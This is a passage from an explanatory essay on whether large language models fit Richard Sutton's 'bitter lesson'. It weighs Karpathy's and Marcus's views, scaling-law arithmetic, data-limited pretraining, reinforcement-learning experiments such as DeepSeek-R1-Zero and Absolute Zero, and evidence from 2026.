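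Karpathy first defends LLMs on memory, writing that Sutton didn't fully respond when Patel brought up in-context learning. Developers are extending it with written notes, such as the CLAUDE.md files that a coding agent reads. In the October interview, Patel estimated that one 70-billion-parameter model stores about 0.07 bits in its weights per token of training text, but 320 kilobytes per token of current input, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the current input to working memory.

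But working memory doesn't last. Karpathy thinks people distill the day's events into their brains during sleep and LLMs have no equivalent, so he accepts the gap that Sutton complains about. A model could in principle write its own reflections and train on them, but if it is asked to think about the same chapter ten times, it gives nearly identical answers, and too much training on them makes it worse. Unlike Sutton, who rejects synthetic data, Karpathy treats the lack of variety as a research problem and thinks labs could probably reduce it.

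### Has he changed his mind?

In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, posted on 19 December, Karpathy (2025) gave RL most of the credit for that year's progress. Labs had begun training models at length on tasks with automatically checkable answers, using computation they had intended for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size but learned to break problems into steps and to backtrack. He pointed out that people could hardly have demonstrated these strategies, because nobody knows what the best reasoning looks like for an LLM, so the model has to find what works for it. This is learning from experience in something like Sutton's sense, although engineers still choose the tasks. The post doesn't contradict Karpathy's complaints in October, because he had said then that RL can discover solutions no person would think of.

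Karpathy went further in the same direction with a small experiment in March 2026. He had spent months tuning the training setup for a small language model by hand, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. An AI agent then worked on it for one night and found improvements he had missed. He concluded that researchers should take themselves out of the loop wherever there is an objective measure of success. Search beat expertise, much as in Sutton's examples, but an LLM full of human knowledge did the searching. Fortune (2026) noted that the agent wasn't refining its own training setup.

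At a Sequoia Capital event, Karpathy kept the same picture of LLMs, describing pretraining as the substrate, with RL "bolted on top" (Karpathy, 2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). He published the transcript on 30 April after an LLM had tidied it. He admitted that the contrast between ghosts and animals was "a little philosophical" and might have no direct practical use. His chess example also supports Sutton's complaint about human input. Karpathy attributes much of GPT-4's large improvement over GPT-3.5 at chess to someone at OpenAI having added a large amount of chess data to pretraining, though some people took the improvement as a sign of general progress.

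His opinion of what LLMs can do has changed much more. In October 2025 he said coding agents were "not net useful" for nanochat, and that agents would need about a decade to work like employees. At the Sequoia event he said he could hardly remember correcting their code since December. By 9 June 2026 he was describing working software as something that "comes out on a tap", in a comment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that the programmer Willison quoted on his blog.

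Karpathy's October 2025 verdict appears to be his latest detailed statement on the bitter lesson, since he mentions it in neither the year-in-review post nor the Sequoia talk. His pretraining job at Anthropic fits that verdict. Axios reported that he would help start a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research.

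## Do language models fit the bitter lesson?

Whether LLMs are "practically" bitter lesson pilled, as Karpathy thinks, depends on what a system has to do to qualify. People who argue about this use at least three tests, often without saying which one they mean:

- Does performance rise as developers add computation?
- Can it keep rising without more data from people?
- Did the designers avoid building in their own knowledge of the domain?

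AlphaZero passes all three tests, except that its designers supplied the rules of the game, while a hand-written grammar passes none. LLMs pass the computation test but fail the data test, at least in pretraining. Whether they pass the design test depends on whether training text counts as built-in knowledge.

### What a scaling law predicts when text runs out

A well-known scaling law covers both computation and data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula for the loss L, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

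L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can always guess a writer's next word. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, halving the size term takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text.

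Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so developers can spend extra computation on a larger model, on more text, or on both. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size and the amount of text about equally. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used the same computation but had four times as many parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

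Now suppose developers have 15 trillion tokens and can't get more. The table shows what the formula predicts as they enlarge the model. The last row shows the prediction if they do find more text.

| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 0.074 | 0.084 | 1.848 |
| 10 trillion | 15 trillion | 0.015 | 0.084 | 1.789 |
| Unlimited | 15 trillion | 0 | 0.084 | 1.774 |
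| 1 trillion | 150 trillion | 0.034 | 0.044 | 1.768 |

Going from 100 billion to 10 trillion parameters takes 100 times as much computation. The loss falls, so the model passes the computation test, but the data term stays the same. The model in the last row uses the same computation as the 10-trillion-parameter model, and its loss is lower than an infinitely large model could reach with the original text.

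These figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts for current models. The formula was fitted in 2022 to models with at most about 16 billion parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that it predicts poorly outside the range of models used to fit it, and that its errors grow as the amount of computation moves further from that range. The formula also assumes that a model sees fresh text throughout training, so it can't describe what happens when developers reuse text, which they will increasingly have to do.

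### Getting more out of the same text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining quadruples every year. They asked how developers should train a model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. To make the experiments feasible, they started with only 200 million tokens and models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

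Repeating the text and enlarging the model helped only up to a point. Beyond it the models overfit, which means they learned the peculiarities of their training text and got worse at predicting new text. The model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss was 3.75. The researchers then raised weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero and discourages memorization, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Larger models then did better again, and extrapolating the trend gave an estimated loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. Combining the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the estimated limit to 3.17.

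The standard method would need about five times as much text to match that limit. The limit is an extrapolation, so a more solid figure comes from the best combination actually trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. The standard method would need 3.75 times as much text to match that combination.

So computation can replace some human data, which the 2022 formula doesn't account for. If computation quadruples every year and developers split it equally between model size and text, they need twice as much text each year, so a fivefold gain would last a little over two years. The researchers predict that the gain would hold for larger datasets, but the largest they tried had 1.6 billion tokens, roughly one nine-thousandth of the 15 trillion in the example.

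Kim and colleagues also used a 300-million-parameter model to generate text, mixed this with the real text, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model predicted unseen text better than the first model did, even though it was trained on no additional human-written text.

### Does text count as built-in knowledge?

Anna Rogers, a natural language processing researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, distinguishes two readings of Sutton in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), published in the blog-post track of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The "soft" reading is that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation. The "hard" reading is that scale is all you need. Rogers doubts that many people in her field believe the hard reading, since large models still get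 facts wrong and confuse the text they are given with instructions. She mainly asks whether LLMs support even the soft reading.

Sutton's essay warns researchers about using their own knowledge of a domain. Rogers thinks this warning leaves a giant loophole, because researchers can keep linguistics out of the program and still train it on what millions of other people know. In her view, scaling has made language models more dependent on handcrafted knowledge and given researchers less control over it.

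Rogers blames the analogy with chess and Go, where a program can generate its own data and all of it is equally reliable. But somebody has to write text first, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Her best evidence is "data ablations", in which developers choose training data to do well on particular benchmarks. She compares this to old rule-based AI, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern instead of writing the patterns themselves. She also mentions that OpenAI had privileged access to FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult math problems, but this is weaker evidence because it doesn't show that anyone trained on the problems.

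Better data has mattered. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of public datasets and training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. They estimate that improvements in data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, compared with 3.7 times for improvements in the models.

Not all of this counts as human knowledge, though. The 2019 dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers could train a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model, so learned judgment had partly replaced human judgment. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity for almost all the data and can separate the useful parts themselves. They haven't tested this at large scale, but if they are right, data selection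 has followed the same pattern as Sutton's examples, helping at first and then mattering less as computation grew.

A good reply to the loophole argument is that learning from text is very different from writing rules. One of Rogers's slides quotes the speech-recognition pioneer Frederick Jelinek, who joked that his recognizer improved every time he fired a linguist. He still needed recordings of people talking, but nobody had to work out what the recordings contained. Likewise, nobody tells an LLM how Finnish verbs work. The same training procedure works for Finnish, Python and chemistry, and more text helps even if no researcher understands it. Sutton's essay counts speech recognition as a success for the lesson, and by that standard LLMs pass the design test fairly well. The reply doesn't help with the data test, because someone still has to write the text.

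Sutton rejects using LLMs to write training data, and Rogers thinks such synthetic data can improve only a model's grasp of form. A model can generate thousands of summaries to teach another model what a summary looks like, but the facts in them must still come from people. The experiment with self-generated text is consistent with this, since the new model made better use of the same information.

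The claim is too strong where a computer can check the result. If a model writes a program and a computer runs it, the output is a fact that no person supplied. Rogers allows for this by limiting her argument to domains where a large part of what a model has to capture is human knowledge, not only physics or logic. A model can't derive this year's tax rules or a new slang word by checking its own work. She therefore wants methods that trace a model's output back to its training data, so that developers can acknowledge and reward the people who wrote it.

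### How far does reinforcement learning loosen the dependence?

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experiment in which the Chinese company DeepSeek skipped supervised finetuning and went straight from pretraining to RL. The model wrote a group of answers to each question, and fixed rules scored them. A math answer earned a reward if its final result was correct, and a program earned one if it passed its tests. Answers earned a further reward for laying out the reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek then compared each reward with the group's average and made the better answers more likely.

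On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. The model learned to reason for longer and recheck its earlier steps, although nobody had shown it how to do either.

The "Zero" in R1-Zero recalls AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights, but DeepSeek started with a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about as much text as in the worked example. The scoring method needs a pretrained model because a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. People also supplied the questions and the correct answers. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek gave its main model, R1, thousands of examples before RL. The experiment shows that a pretrained model can learn to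 reason without demonstrations, which is a smaller achievement than learning from scratch.

Later that year, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) removed the human questions as well. One model both invented problems and solved them. It had to predict a short program's output, find an input that would make a program produce a given output, or write a program that fitted several examples. A computer ran the code to check each answer. The model received a larger reward for posing harder problems, but none if it always failed to solve them, which encouraged it to pose problems just within reach.

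The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter coding model. Training raised its average score from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics benchmarks, though the training used only code. Overall, it slightly outperformed similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. Larger models also gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

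This is the closest of these experiments to AlphaZero's self-play, since computation produces the new training data. But the base model had already trained on a huge amount of human text and code, and the researchers chose the three kinds of problem and the reward formula. In domains with a reliable checker, RL has reduced the dependence on human data after pretraining, but neither experiment removes the need for human data in pretraining.

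### The evidence of late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. A computer checked every step of the proof, and the Lean community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

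Nobody had written these proofs down before, so starting from human text doesn't confine a model to what people already know. This counts against the view that imitation limits models to the human level. It counts less against Sutton, who had already set mathematics apart because its rules are known in advance. The proofs also don't show that human knowledge had become unnecessary, since Claude had learned from the mathematical literature and Alpöge guided its approach for much of the way.

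The data on pretraining are harder to interpret. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code, which it had held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This is the opposite of what we would expect if labs had stopped making progress when text became scarce.

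But we can't tell from the loss alone why it fell. OpenAI may have used more computation, better data, better algorithms, or all three. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was catching up, so two years of ordinary research arrived at once. The measurement may also be off. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that it held out only a small amount of data. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), measures of what the models can do didn't speed up as much.

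One reason for the mismatch is that pretraining loss doesn't capture the effect of RL. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to RL. The effect is smaller for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. These results fit Sutton's emphasis on learning from reward better than they fit the idea that models improve simply by training on more text.

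Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The 10-trillion-parameter model in the worked example would take 9 × 10^26 operations.

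This is strong evidence against the hard reading, on which scale is all you need. It doesn't refute Sutton, because a better way of training a network doesn't necessarily build in knowledge about language, and he asked for algorithms that make good use of computation. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes innovations that do this directly. They help little, or even do harm, in small training runs, and their benefit grows with computation.

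The transformer, the type of network behind modern LLMs, is an example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates its advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network for processing sequences. In training runs of about 10^15 operations, switching to the transformer helped as much as a sixfold increase in computation. At 10^17 operations, it helped as much as a 28-fold increase, and extrapolating to the computation available when researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 gives about 91-fold. Someone had to invent the transformer, but it would have been much less useful without enough computation.

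Kaplan's statement could still obscure a good deal of human input. Algorithmic progress in the broad sense includes better data, which accounted for most of the efficiency gains in Patel and Han's small models. To judge whether language models fit the lesson, we would need to know how much of that data people wrote or selected and how much came from computation, but labs seldom publish this.

### Marcus and Sutton draw opposite remedies

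In *Game over for pure LLMs*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took Sutton's interview with Patel as vindication. He had long thought the essay overstated, and was about to criticize it in a talk at the Royal Society when he saw a summary of the interview. He wrote that one could replace Sutton's name with his own without changing a word. In *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, Marcus (2025) added that Sutton had thanked him for his critiques and agreed.

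Sutton and Marcus agree that predicting text isn't enough and that an intelligent system needs a world model. But Sutton complains that LLMs take in too much from people, whereas Marcus wants designers to build in more structure. He favours innate constraints and neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Sutton warns against something close to this in "The Bitter Lesson", so his criticism of LLMs doesn't support Marcus's alternative. Marcus acknowledges the disagreement and thinks "quite likely we need some of both".

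The proofs of late 2026 have made the "game over" in Marcus's title out of date, at least for mathematics. Marcus could answer that he was writing about pure LLMs, and that Lean is a symbolic system that people designed. But Lean resembles the rules of Go, which determine whether a move is legal, not whether it is good. Marcus made a related argument in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), pointing out that AlphaZero's designers had built in a procedure for searching through possible moves. But search is one of Sutton's two general methods, so both men can cite AlphaZero as support.
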